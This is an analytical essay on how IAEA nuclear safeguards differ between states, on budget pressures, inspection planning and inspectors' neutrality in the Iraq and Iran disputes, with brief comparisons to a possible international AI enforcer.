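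India has the most elaborate arrangement. In 1974 it tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries gradually stopped nuclear trade with states that lacked comprehensive safeguards. In 2005 the United States offered to reopen that trade if India separated its civilian plants from its military ones and let inspectors into the civilian ones. India's 2006 plan classed 14 of its 22 power reactors, finished or under construction, as civilian. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did its fast breeder reactors and its weapons plants.

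The Board approved the agreement on 1 August 2008, and the supplier countries exempted India from their rule the next month. India alone decides which plants are civilian, including any it builds later. But once it has listed a plant, safeguards end only when India and the agency agree that the plant is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. India is therefore less free to remove a plant from safeguards than the five nuclear-weapon states are to withdraw material. India also brought a Protocol into force in July 2014, but it mainly covers reports on exports and gives inspectors no complementary access.

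Supporters of the deal said it would bring inspectors into reactors they had never been allowed to see, and it did. Critics replied that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. Inspectors cannot settle that question, because they can confirm that the imported uranium stayed in civilian reactors but not what India did with its own.

### The bargaining of 1996 and 1997

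When governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, they could have narrowed these differences. The Secretariat had written its drafts only for states with comprehensive agreements. Egypt wanted the text to call for safeguards "in a universal and non-discriminatory manner". Rosenthal and colleagues record that most states wanted at least a title that did not limit the Protocol to comprehensive agreements. The nuclear-weapon states sided with India against that majority.

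Spain made the best practical case for including every country. It accepted that searching for undeclared material made sense only in countries that had promised to declare all their nuclear material. But it argued that inspectors would need other countries' help to find undeclared material, so those countries should accept whichever measures were relevant to them. For example, a report from an exporter in a nuclear-weapon state could expose a secret buyer elsewhere. Brazil objected to letting states choose which measures to accept.

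By January 1997 the five nuclear-weapon states had made some concessions, because countries such as Germany and Japan did not want to accept the new obligations alone. The chairman said he understood that the five had been considering how their commitments and those of other states could proceed with "a certain degree of parallelism". Britain then presented a text the five had worked out together, and the United States said they would not agree to anything stronger. Under this text, each nuclear-weapon state would identify for itself which measures could serve the Protocol's aims, and those measures had to be consistent with its duty under Article I of the NPT not to help other countries get nuclear weapons.

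Australia proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states make this choice "in consultation with the Agency", so that the agency could say which measures it would find most useful. China and Russia asked for the phrase to be removed. Mexico wanted to keep it, but the chairman judged it useful rather than essential and left it out. Japan pointed out that the agency could start such consultations anyway. The phrase would have required the five states only to consult the agency, not to follow its advice, and China and Russia still objected to it.

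The five nuclear-weapon states announced their choices when the Board met on 15 May 1997. The United States accepted the whole Protocol except where it applied to places or information of direct importance to national security. France and Britain accepted measures, including complementary access, for activities that involved non-nuclear-weapon states. Russia and China made similar offers but without complementary access. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that the Board could not have reached consensus on the Protocol without these commitments.

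India, Pakistan and Cuba, which were not then under comprehensive safeguards, did not want the text to mention countries like them. About three-quarters of what they said in the committee concerned this objection. The final text invites protocols with other states "that are prepared to accept" some of the measures. Egypt, Syria and Jordan wanted to remove the words "that are prepared". India disliked the whole sentence but defended those words because they made acceptance voluntary. Cuba later joined the NPT and brought a Protocol into force in 2004. By 2023 it was among the states about which the agency had drawn its strongest conclusion.

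### Uranium for submarines

A non-nuclear-weapon state can also lawfully take material out of the inspectors' reach. The NPT forbids it from making nuclear explosives but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering a submarine. Item-specific agreements, however, forbid using the listed items for any military purpose.

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 sets the conditions under which a state can use nuclear material in a military activity without safeguards. The state must tell the agency about the activity and promise not to use the material in nuclear explosives. The two then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Until then, the state must keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The agency's consent covers only matters such as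 timing, procedures and reporting. The agency has no say over the military activity and no right to classified information about it.

No state has yet used this clause. Australia is likely to be the first, under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with the United States and Britain. Its submarines will run on weapon-grade uranium, of which about 28 kg is a significant quantity. A single reactor core holds hundreds of kilograms and should last about 30 years without refuelling. If the same uranium were in storage, inspectors would aim to detect its diversion within a month.

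Australia has offered unusually strong reassurance. Its partners are to deliver the reactors as sealed, welded units, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Its Protocol has been in force since December 1997, longer than any other on the agency's list. In June 2026 Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna told the Board that consultations on the arrangement were continuing and fell entirely within the agency's mandate (*Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). China disagrees and has argued that all member states should settle the matter together.

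Brazil is a harder case because it plans to build its own naval reactor and make the fuel in its own plants, and it has no Protocol. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, has a separate clause on naval propulsion that calls for "special procedures". The fuel will be low-enriched, which makes it much less dangerous than Australia's, but Brazil has the technology to enrich it further. In 2025 the agency was still consulting with states planning naval reactors, according to the European Union.

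The terms will matter for other countries too. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it had decided to build naval reactors in the future. If Australia gets terms that let inspectors see very little, the agency will find it hard to demand much more access from a government it trusts less.

### Does the treaty justify the difference?

Defenders of the system answer the charge of discrimination by pointing out that the NPT requires safeguards only in non-nuclear-weapon states. This argument is largely convincing for the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes. Inspectors check that civilian material does not end up in weapons, and there is little point in checking this in a country that openly makes them. Russia added that inspecting the vast number of nuclear facilities in these countries would be expensive.

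However, the treaty does not explain everything the five refused. Article I is a good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from warhead designs, but France and Britain accepted complementary access even though the article binds them as much as Russia and China.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the treaty cannot justify their lighter treatment. They argue, correctly in law, that a state is not bound by a treaty it has refused. But by staying out, they kept both their weapons and their freedom from most inspections. India later also gained access to nuclear trade that suppliers had reserved for countries under full safeguards. The complaint of double standards is strongest here, although it does not excuse Iran from obligations it accepted.

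Small countries with no reactors also get few inspections, but because they have little nuclear material to inspect. The five nuclear-weapon states are inspected lightly because of a treaty they helped write. They also have great influence over the agency, since all five almost always hold reserved seats on its Board, as India usually does. These six governments can vote for tougher inspections knowing that few will take place at their own plants.

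Germany, Japan and other countries that expected inspectors to use the new powers on them had enough influence in 1997 to cut back the Protocol and make the nuclear-weapon states accept part of it. The IAEA's mandate probably stayed narrow partly because some of the governments that shaped it were also subject to full inspection.

The United States and China, which lead in advanced AI, might want a similar exemption from an AI enforcer. That exemption would weaken an AI enforcer more than it weakens the IAEA. The NPT is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading beyond five countries, and inspectors can do much of that work without entering an American or Chinese weapons plant. If the danger lies in building the most advanced AI systems, an enforcer that exempted the countries building them would miss most of what it was created to check. If the two governments were fully inspected, they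 would also have a strong reason to keep the enforcer's mandate narrow.

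## How does a limited budget decide where inspectors go?

The United States and China, where inspectors do very little work, together pay 45% of the IAEA's regular budget, and both have been paying late. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an Australian commentary reposted by nuclear-news.

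The IAEA's regular budget, which comes from compulsory dues, is €442.1 million for 2026, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Nuclear verification receives €171.4 million, or 39% of the part that pays for operations. That is about €900,000 per state under safeguards, and it has to cover laboratories, satellite images and analysts in Vienna as well as inspections.

### Thirty-eight people in the field

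The IAEA reported that its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, including travel and rest days. On an average day, about 38 people were away on inspection work worldwide. They had more than 1,300 facilities and other locations to cover, or about eleven days a year for each.

According to the commentary on nuclear-news, the agency has 800 inspectors. That number probably includes everyone in the Department of Safeguards, because 14,000 days split among 800 people is less than 18 days each, too few for people whose main job is to inspect.

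An undated fact sheet that the American Nuclear Society posted for a 2021 meeting lists 212,814 significant quantities of material under safeguards and 13,612 days in the field, or about 16 significant quantities per day. Most of this material is plutonium locked inside spent fuel, which is hard to steal and easy to count, so the ratio looks worse than it is. But the ratio is getting worse. Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, said in the IAEA's summary for 2024 that the amount of material and the number of facilities were still increasing and that the workload "will only keep growing".

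### Who sets the budget

The Director General drafts the budget, a committee of the Board negotiates it, and the General Conference must approve it by a two-thirds majority. In practice governments look for a figure that nobody will block, which favours those who want to spend least. In May 2026 the EU (2026) warned that repeated budget freezes meant cuts in real terms and could not continue without affecting the agency's work, but it still supported another freeze "in the spirit of consensus".

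According to nuclear-news, the main Western contributors, known as the Geneva Group, began imposing "zero real growth" on UN bodies in the 1980s. Under this rule, a budget rises with prices, so it buys the same amount every year. Governments made an exception for the IAEA in 2003 and approved a real increase, mostly for safeguards. More recently, they have moved to "zero nominal growth", a stricter rule that freezes the budget in euros, so inflation reduces what it buys.

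The Secretariat had proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, with a price adjustment of 3.8% a year. Governments refused the adjustment, which cost the agency €51 million over the two years, about €17 million in the first and €34 million in the second. If verification bears its share, it will have about €13 million, or roughly 7%, less in 2027 than under the original proposal.

The budget has little room for this. The agency spent 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025. According to the Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries, salaries and other staff costs already take 74% of the operational budget, and the Director General has capped them at 75%. The gap between current staff costs and the cap is a little over €4 million.

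The Group of 77 also wants the budget to give equal weight to promoting nuclear technology, to safety and to safeguards. Safeguards gets €171.4 million from the regular budget, against about €127 million for the three programmes that mainly serve development. But technical cooperation, the agency's aid to poorer members, gets a further €129 million from outside the regular budget, so promotion receives more overall. The Group replies that this money is neither assured nor predictable, because much of it is voluntary. The complaint is fair, and it means that a government asking for more inspectors has to expect a demand for more development aid, such as cancer clinics, in return.

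### Late dues and voluntary gifts

By May 2026 members owed €124.2 million in regular dues, more than three months of the regular budget. The EU (2026) called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented. The Secretariat has proposed enlarging its cash reserve to one-twelfth of the budget, about €37 million, which would cover less than a third of the unpaid amount.

A member loses its vote once it is two years behind on its contributions. A large contributor can therefore pay many months late without penalty, while the agency still has to pay its inspectors every month. The commentary calls the delays "bullying behaviour" that could influence the agency's priorities. It gives no example of an inspection that changed because of them, but it does describe managers postponing or dropping work.

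The pressure has continued into the autumn. In October, Stricker (2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the reported limits affected two leading non-proliferation agencies, although the State Department itself had said that the agencies directly advance American security. These are presumably the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons.

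Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap. In 2025 they provided about €246 million, or 34.7% of the agency's €708.2 million revenue, down 5.1% from the year before. The 2026 programme lists €159.4 million of operational work that has no regular funding and will go ahead only if donors pay for it. Donors can therefore choose which parts of an agreed programme happen. The Group of 77 warns that relying too much on voluntary contributions could harm the agency's independence. Nuclear security depends on donations even more than safeguards does, but the European Union and its members also support safeguards with money and help in kind.

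### Inspection by formula

The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 expected governments to worry about too many inspections, so they put a ceiling on routine visits. For each power reactor, the agency may use up to one-sixth of a person-year, which is 50 working days. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling is:

Maximum person-days a year = 30 × √E

E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For plutonium these are the same as ordinary kilograms, while for enriched uranium the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could receive up to about 2,680 person-days of inspection. Because of the square root, a plant four times as large gets only twice as many days, although four times as much missing plutonium could go undetected within its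 measurement error.

The agency's budget limits inspections to far less than the ceilings in the treaty text allow. At those ceilings, either five such reprocessing plants or 280 reactors would take nearly all of the 14,000 days the agency spends in the field.

Below the ceiling, the agency relied on detailed criteria for each type of plant. The timeliness goal for a reactor with spent fuel in its pond, for example, required a check every three months, whatever the country. The criteria were easy to defend because any government could see why inspectors had come. But under these criteria, inspectors went where the declared material was. Canada, Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries, took up more than half of the inspection effort, while Iraq, which had a secret plant and few declared ones, was inspected twice a year.

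### Fewer visits for states that open up

The Additional Protocol added work that nobody had fully paid for. Germany, Japan and others had also been told they would get fewer routine inspections in return for accepting it. The result was integrated safeguards, which the agency first applied in Australia in 2001.

A state that steals spent fuel still needs a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. If the agency has searched the whole country and found no sign of such a plant, the stolen fuel is of little immediate use, and inspectors can take longer to notice that it is gone. In these countries, the agency extended its timeliness goal for spent fuel, the time within which it aims to detect a theft, from three months to a year.

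It also began to replace fixed visits with random ones. If a country has ten reactors, quarterly inspections take 40 trips a year. One yearly stocktaking at each reactor, plus surprise visits to four chosen at random, takes 14. Every operator still faces a 40% chance of an extra inspection on a date it can't predict.

A state qualifies for integrated safeguards only after the IAEA has drawn its strongest conclusion about that state and the two have made the necessary arrangements. The IAEA applied integrated safeguards in 70 states in 2023, including Canada, Germany and Japan, and JAEA counts 71 in 2024. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates had the conclusion but was not yet under integrated safeguards.

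The saving depends on the conclusion being right. If the agency has missed a hidden reprocessing plant, it will also be checking the spent fuel less often, so one mistake weakens both defences. This risk seems reasonable where inspectors have broad access and years of consistent evidence, but it would be a poor one if a shortage of money led the agency to draw the conclusion early.

### Paths to a bomb in an imaginary country

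Integrated safeguards already required a plan for the state as a whole. The state-level approach extends such planning to other states, including those without the strongest conclusion. Analysts list the technically plausible ways a state could obtain material for a weapon, which the agency calls acquisition paths. They then decide which steps inspectors most need to watch.

A hypothetical country has two power reactors, a research reactor and a laboratory with hot cells. It imports its fuel and has no declared enrichment or reprocessing plant. The times in the table are invented, but the order is realistic.

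| Path | Material the state would start with | What it would have to do in secret | Time to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | Two fuel assemblies, with 4–5 kg of plutonium in each | Separate the plutonium | 1 year |
| Research reactor | Undeclared natural uranium | Irradiate it in the reactor, then separate the plutonium | 3 years |
| Fresh fuel | About two tonnes of uranium enriched to 4% | Build a centrifuge plant and enrich the uranium further | 5 years |
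| Fully hidden | Undeclared natural uranium | Convert and enrich it | 7 years |

The spent fuel path is the quickest, so the old criteria would concentrate on the ponds. But the spent fuel and research reactor paths both require separating plutonium. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing missing spent fuel, a 30% chance of noticing secret irradiation and a 40% chance of noticing secret separation. If these chances are independent, a government on the spent fuel path has a 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6) of escaping notice, so inspectors catch it 70% of the time. On the research reactor path, it has a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of escaping notice, so inspectors catch it 58% of the time.

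If the agency can afford only one improvement, it could visit the ponds more often, which might raise the chance of noticing missing fuel from 50% to 70%. Detection would rise to 82% on the first path but stay at 58% on the second, so a careful government would choose the second. Spending the same money on the hot cells, dust samples and visits to suspicious buildings might instead raise the chance of noticing separation from 40% to 60%. Detection would then be 72% on the second path and 80% on the first, only two points lower than with more visits to the ponds.

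The plan would change as the country's capabilities changed. If it built larger hot cells, it could separate plutonium sooner, and inspectors would have to go back to the ponds more often. If it started training centrifuge engineers, the fresh fuel path would become shorter.

The method's weakness is its inputs. The agency can estimate from its sampling plan how likely it is to notice missing fuel, but nobody can measure the chance of finding a hidden laboratory. Staff in Vienna have to judge that chance, and their judgement determines which countries and buildings get inspectors.

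### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

When the Secretariat set out to extend the approach, which the agency also calls the state-level concept, to all states, Russia led the opposition. Several non-aligned countries, including Iran, shared its doubts. They objected that officials had developed the concept without proper Board approval. They feared that the factors used to judge a state would be subjective, and that two countries with the same plants would be treated differently because one had powerful enemies. They also distrusted the use of intelligence supplied by other governments.

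The timing helps explain the strong feelings. Amano's annex on Iranian weapons work, which Russia had opposed, had come out only the year before, and the invasion of Iraq was also a recent memory. In March 2003 ElBaradei had told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. That episode supports both sides, since a government had passed on forged evidence and the agency's staff had exposed it.

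In September 2012 the General Conference asked for an explanation. The Secretariat answered in August 2013 with GOV/2013/38, which presented the approach as a development of existing practice. Many governments found the paper too vague. After another year of consultations, the Secretariat issued a much longer paper, GOV/2014/41, which the IAEA calls the Supplementary Document.

In that second round, the Secretariat gave assurances that the approach would create no new rights or obligations for states or the agency, and would stay within each state's own safeguards agreement. The agency would not use it to get Protocol-style access from a state that had no Protocol. It would consult states when developing and applying their plans, and would use safeguards information only for safeguards. It would use path analysis to examine what a state could technically do, without judging the state's intentions.

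The Secretariat also listed six factors it would consider: the type of agreement and the conclusion already drawn, the state's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities, the quality of its national accounting system, the measures the agency can use there, the state's cooperation, and the agency's past experience in the country. The General Conference welcomed the assurances in September 2014, and the agency went ahead.

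Russia was right about the loss of transparency. A government can check a formula, but it can't check whether analysts have ranked its research reactor fairly against another state's, because the agency keeps its plans for individual states confidential. "Cooperation" is also so broad a term that exercising the legal right to refuse a particular inspector might count against a state.

But the critics' preferred remedy, uniform treatment of plants, was worse. It had concentrated inspectors in a few industrial democracies and left the agency knowing almost nothing about places like Al Tarmiya. Looking beyond the single plant was also less new than the critics suggested. Under paragraph 81 of INFCIRC/153, the agency already had to consider the features of a state's fuel cycle and the quality of its accounting when deciding how often to inspect. The larger change was that more depended on such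 judgements. Twelve years later the European Union, which supports the approach, was still asking for more information about it.

### Did scarcity keep the mandate narrow?

A limited budget has kept inspectors away from some peripheral work. When every visit has to come out of a fixed total, managers protect the work that safeguards agreements require and drop the rest, as they did with checks on South Africa's former weapons machinery. A shortage of money also gives them a dependable reason to refuse new tasks without arguing about the law.

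Within the nuclear field, however, scarcity gave the agency more discretion, because an agency that could afford to visit everything by formula would have had less reason to choose. Inspectors began to examine whole countries because of Iraq's hidden programme, and a richer agency would have had to do that too. But because money was short, they made up for the extra work by visiting declared plants less often, so the Secretariat's judgement about a country now affects how many inspectors go there. An AI enforcer with cheap automated inspectors would have much less need to choose, but it could no longer use a lack of money as the easiest excuse for leaving things alone.

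The agency gained discretion over where to look for nuclear material. The assurances of 2014 tied that discretion to existing agreements, and governments continued to decide each year how much inspection to fund. On balance, the budget has limited how much the agency inspects much more reliably than what it inspects. It was mainly the law and the Board that kept inspectors to nuclear material, and they would have had to do so even if every member had paid on time.

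## Do professional norms keep inspectors to their task?

The law and the Board limit what inspectors may look for, but the inspectors themselves have to describe what they find. When workers at Iran's Isfahan plant cut the agency's seals in August 2005, an inspector could report that the seals were broken and the plant was running. Inspectors leave questions of intent, such as whether Iran had given up on diplomacy or wanted a bomb, to governments. This restraint is partly a rule and partly a professional habit, and it came under most pressure when governments were arguing about war.

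### Learning to tie a knot

Article VII of the IAEA Statute makes efficiency, technical competence and integrity the main grounds for hiring staff. The agency must also give some weight to recruiting from many countries and to member states' contributions. Inspectors typically have a background in physics, chemistry or engineering.

In *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, the anthropologist Weichselbraun describes practising applying seals beside four newly hired inspectors when she was an intern in the agency's training section. The metal seal is a two-part button. An inspector threads string or wire through it, ties a triple square knot and snaps on a cap that hides the knot. Beforehand, technicians have scratched a pattern by hand into solder inside the cap and photographed it. When the seal returns to Vienna, they cut it open and compare the scratches with the photograph. A seal costs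 up to $40, of which only $3 is for material and the rest is for administration.

Trainers regarded a sloppy knot as a sign of a poor inspector, and the agency has an error code for it, so new staff learn early that colleagues will judge them on procedure. If a seal comes back in doubtful condition, the inspector first looks for an ordinary cause, such as a maintenance crew hitting it with a tool. They may check camera footage or ask the operator what happened. If the seal protected a large amount of nuclear material, someone has to return quickly and recount the material. One inspector told Weichselbraun that everyone then tries to find "a credible story".

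This routine protects states from hasty accusations, but it can also make inspectors complacent. Technicians called the metal seal robust because nobody had defeated it in more than forty years. Weichselbraun quotes a seal expert's reply that, by definition, "defeated seals are never detected". Inspectors before 1991 also followed their procedures carefully but missed most of Iraq's programme.

### Secrets, objections and second opinions

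The Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn at work. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency may not pass what it learns in a country to other states, but it may give the Board the specific information the Board needs to do its job. This exception is necessary, but it puts sensitive facts in the hands of many governments. When Iran's foreign ministry published two replies to the agency's May 2025 report on Iran, the Board had not yet released the report, as a long-standing safeguards staff member noted in *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025). By then journalists had described the report in detail. A government that sees its secrets in a newspaper can't easily tell whether an inspector or a diplomat leaked them.

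In June 2025 Grossi said that Iran had itself obtained confidential agency documents some years earlier.

The state's right to reject inspectors puts a different pressure on them. In June 2010 Iran barred two inspectors, saying they had falsely reported that equipment was missing from a laboratory in Tehran. The agency stood by the inspectors and the report. The threat of being barred gives inspectors a good reason to write only what they can document, but it could also tempt them to leave out awkward findings.

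A team of inspectors and analysts evaluates the evidence about a country, and a committee from across the department reviews its work, so no single inspector decides the agency's conclusion. The review can catch a weak inference or a personal grudge. But the reviewers work for the same organisation and use confidential evidence, so outside scientists can't repeat the check as they could with a published experiment.

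The resulting reports use cautious phrases such as "no indication" and "not in a position to verify". Even the agency's term for a warning sign, "anomaly", refers to something inspectors can see. Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* quotes the glossary's definition, "an unusual observable condition which might result from diversion". "Might result" leaves room for an innocent explanation.

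### Who decides what a broken seal means?

Iran removed IAEA seals three times between 2004 and 2006. Weichselbraun's account of the removals shows how differently inspectors and governments can treat the same act.

| When | What the seals were on | Effect on monitoring | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2004 | Research centrifuges | The agency said its monitoring could not be considered effective | In November, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend the work |
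| August 2005 | Uranium-conversion equipment at Isfahan | Monitoring continued | An emergency Board meeting, and a finding of non-compliance in September |
| January 2006 | Centrifuges at Natanz | Less than in 2004 | The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February |

The first removal of seals did the most damage to monitoring but had the mildest consequences. Years later, an Iranian diplomat who had taken part in the talks did not count it. Weichselbraun attributes the difference to the Paris Agreement of November 2004, which made keeping the seals intact part of a promise to three European governments, so breaking them in 2005 was a breach of trust as well as a technical problem.

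That is probably only part of the explanation. In 2005 and 2006 Iran was also restarting more important work, under a new and more confrontational president. But her main point holds, because a broken seal shows only that someone opened it. In February 2006 the Board's resolution cited "a lack of confidence in Iran's intentions", the first time a Board resolution on the case had mentioned intentions. Governments wrote that sentence after the inspectors had supplied the facts about seals, centrifuges and undeclared work.

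Two historical accounts help explain why the staff keep to this division of labour. Robert Brown argues in *Nuclear Authority* (2015) that states came to accept the agency's judgements partly because it offered politically neutral expertise that was useful to them. If he is right, inspectors who speculated about motives would risk the agency's influence. Elisabeth Roehrlich argues in *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) that the agency's double mandate, to promote nuclear technology as well as control it, was pivotal to its acceptance. These sources of acceptance don't guarantee neutrality, however, because an agency that depends on being useful also has a reason to please its most powerful members.

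The habit is also harder to keep than it was. Bytchkov and Carlson write that before 1991 an inspector's professional culture amounted to knowing the agency's fixed criteria and procedures. Inspectors now help design the plan for each state and weigh many kinds of information, which gives qualitative results. A seal is much easier to describe neutrally than a whole country, and this was part of what Russia and others feared about the state-level approach.

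### ElBaradei and the invasion of Iraq

In 2002 the US government said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The two best-known pieces of evidence were Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, and an alleged deal to buy uranium from Niger. Inspectors returned to Iraq that November with the wide powers from the Security Council.

Iraq said it wanted the 81 mm tubes to make copies of an existing artillery rocket. Inspectors examined its rocket production, its purchasing records and the tubes' specifications, and interviewed Iraqi staff. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the tubes were unlikely to have been for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. He said the question was still under review.

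The agency took less time to reject the Niger claim. It received the documents only in early 2003 and compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic". He did not say who had forged them or why. Overall, he reported "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme".

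Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television nine days later that ElBaradei was wrong, and that the agency had consistently underestimated Iraq. The agency's record before 1991 was a fair reason for doubt, but Cheney offered no evidence of a revived programme or of a mistake in the inspectors' analysis. After the invasion, American investigators searched Iraq with full access to its sites and scientists. In 2004 they reported that they had found no sign of a concerted effort to restart the programme after 1991.

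The inspectors' restraint therefore served them well when the pressure was greatest, but it did not prevent the war. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, argues that the agency's earlier failures in Iraq had lowered its standing in Washington. Its accurate findings in 2003 could not quickly restore that standing.

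American officials later made a similar complaint about ElBaradei's handling of Iran. His November 2003 report described years of secret nuclear work but did not declare Iran non-compliant, and he later declined to publish the file on possible warhead work. The complaint is fair only if he held back evidence solid enough to report. The agency's 2015 assessment partly supports his critics, because it confirmed that Iran had made an organised effort at such work. But much of the file was unverified in his time, and caution about governments' unverified claims had just proved right in Iraq.

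ElBaradei did have opinions about motives. In his memoir, which Weichselbraun cites, he wrote that the Americans seemed to be "hoping the Iranians would trip up" during inspections. He published this in 2011, after he had left office.

### Amano and the American cables

In late 2010 newspapers published American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had obtained. One, from October 2009, described a private conversation between the American ambassador and Amano, who was about to take over from ElBaradei. According to the cable, Amano said he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. He also said he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent.

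The cable is good evidence that Amano sympathised with Washington, although it is an American diplomat's summary and he may have been flattering a government whose support he needed. To show that his sympathy had corrupted the agency's work, his accusers needed to identify a finding that went beyond the evidence, or one that he had suppressed because Washington disliked it.

Their best example is the 2011 annex on warhead work, in which Amano published much of what ElBaradei had held back, and it fits the cable. But publishing the allegations doesn't mean he invented them, and in 2015 the agency confirmed some of the annex's claims and weakened others.

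The 2015 assessment is a poor test of Amano's independence, because Washington also wanted the file closed. A better test came in May 2018, when President Trump denounced the deal and left it. The next day, Amano said that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. Washington may have influenced what he published and when, but here he reported a finding that was inconvenient for it.

### Grossi and the attacks on Iran

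Iran was complaining about the agency long before Grossi led it. In April 1985, during the war in which Iraq bombed the unfinished Bushehr power plant, the Iranian official Reza Amrollahi wrote to Blix that the agency was either "totally impotent" or "strongly biased". BASIC's *Echoes of the Past* quotes the letter. The 2025 charges were more serious, because Iran said the agency's work had helped its enemies start a war.

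Iran claimed that the agency's report of May 2025 was politically motivated and gave Israel and the United States a pretext for their attacks. These claims need different evidence. To show bias, Iran had to find statements in the report that the inspectors' evidence did not support, and to show that the report caused the attacks, it had to show that Israel would not have attacked without it.

RUSI's Darya Dolzikova finds the accusation of bias unconvincing. She points out that the agency has raised concerns about Iran in many technical reports under several Directors General. Her view carries some weight because she has herself criticised Grossi for being "too forward leaning" on certain questions. A consistent record alone would not rule out a bias shared by the whole institution. But the agency also helped Iran's case by stating in the report that it had no credible indications of a current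 undeclared structured programme. Grossi repeated the point in a television interview a few days after the attacks began, saying that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that he had said so too late, although the statement was already in the report that Iran was complaining about.

The pretext claim is stronger, but it mostly concerns other governments. Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking, according to RUSI, although it may have timed the strikes to follow the Board's finding. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said in September 2026 that certain countries were using the agency's reports to build legal cases against others, according to Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026). That is true, and the reports are meant for that use, since the Board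 cannot judge a state's compliance without them. An attacker can use an accurate report to justify a war even if the agency did nothing wrong.

Iranian media also alleged in June 2025 that documents taken from Israel showed Grossi coordinating closely with Israeli officials, and that the agency had passed on the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. A Director General routinely talks to ambassadors, so evidence of contact would prove little. Iran had to show that particular confidential information had reached Israel through the agency's staff. That is difficult, because Israel has spied on the nuclear programme for years and stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, so it could have learned the names in other ways. Nobody outside Iran has independently confirmed the allegation. But the agency can't prove that no employee ever leaked anything, and the suspicion is understandable given how American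 intelligence used UNSCOM in Iraq.

In November 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna accused Grossi of a double standard over attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026). Grossi had repeatedly condemned such attacks, including those in Iran. He had also frustrated Ukraine by refusing to blame Russia directly for violations at the Zaporizhzhia power plant, which Russian forces occupy. So his reluctance to name culprits has disappointed governments on opposite sides.

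### Votes are political

Iran's charge of politicization is much more convincing against the Board, where RUSI concedes that it "may technically hold some water". The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the June 2025 resolution. The vote was not unanimous, and the resolution relied on a report that an earlier Board resolution had requested. The same four governments proposed the resolution of 9 September 2026, which finally reported Iran to the Security Council. It passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Rahman (2026), in *Iran Accuses IAEA of Political Bias*, says that China, Russia and Niger voted against it and that Western lobbying forced several countries to vote in favour.

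Lobbying is normal on a board of governments, and it doesn't make the facts behind a resolution false. Iran's spokesman argued that any non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks could explain why inspectors could not enter the bombed plants, but they cannot explain Iran's failure to cooperate over uranium traces at undeclared sites, which ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives as the main reason for the referral. That dispute began years before the attacks.

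But the Secretariat and the Board are not fully separate. The Board decides which reports to request, and the Director General decides how much emphasis to give the findings. In 2025 governments requested a report and used it within two weeks of receiving it. Each finding can be sound even when governments chose the report's subject and timing for political reasons, and the inspectors' habits give Iran little protection against that.

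### A Director General looking for another job

While his agency was reporting on Iran, Grossi was running for UN Secretary-General. Argentina nominated him in November 2025. To win, a candidate needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members. Grossi therefore had to be acceptable to the United States, Britain and France, which wanted more pressure on Iran, and to Russia and China, which opposed it.

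This was a real conflict of interest, whether or not it changed anything he wrote. To show that it did, an accuser would need to identify a finding or delay explained by his campaign rather than by the evidence. The May 2025 report came out six months before his nomination, though he may already have wanted the post. He also had conflicting incentives, since any report that pleased Washington risked leading Moscow or Beijing to veto his candidacy.

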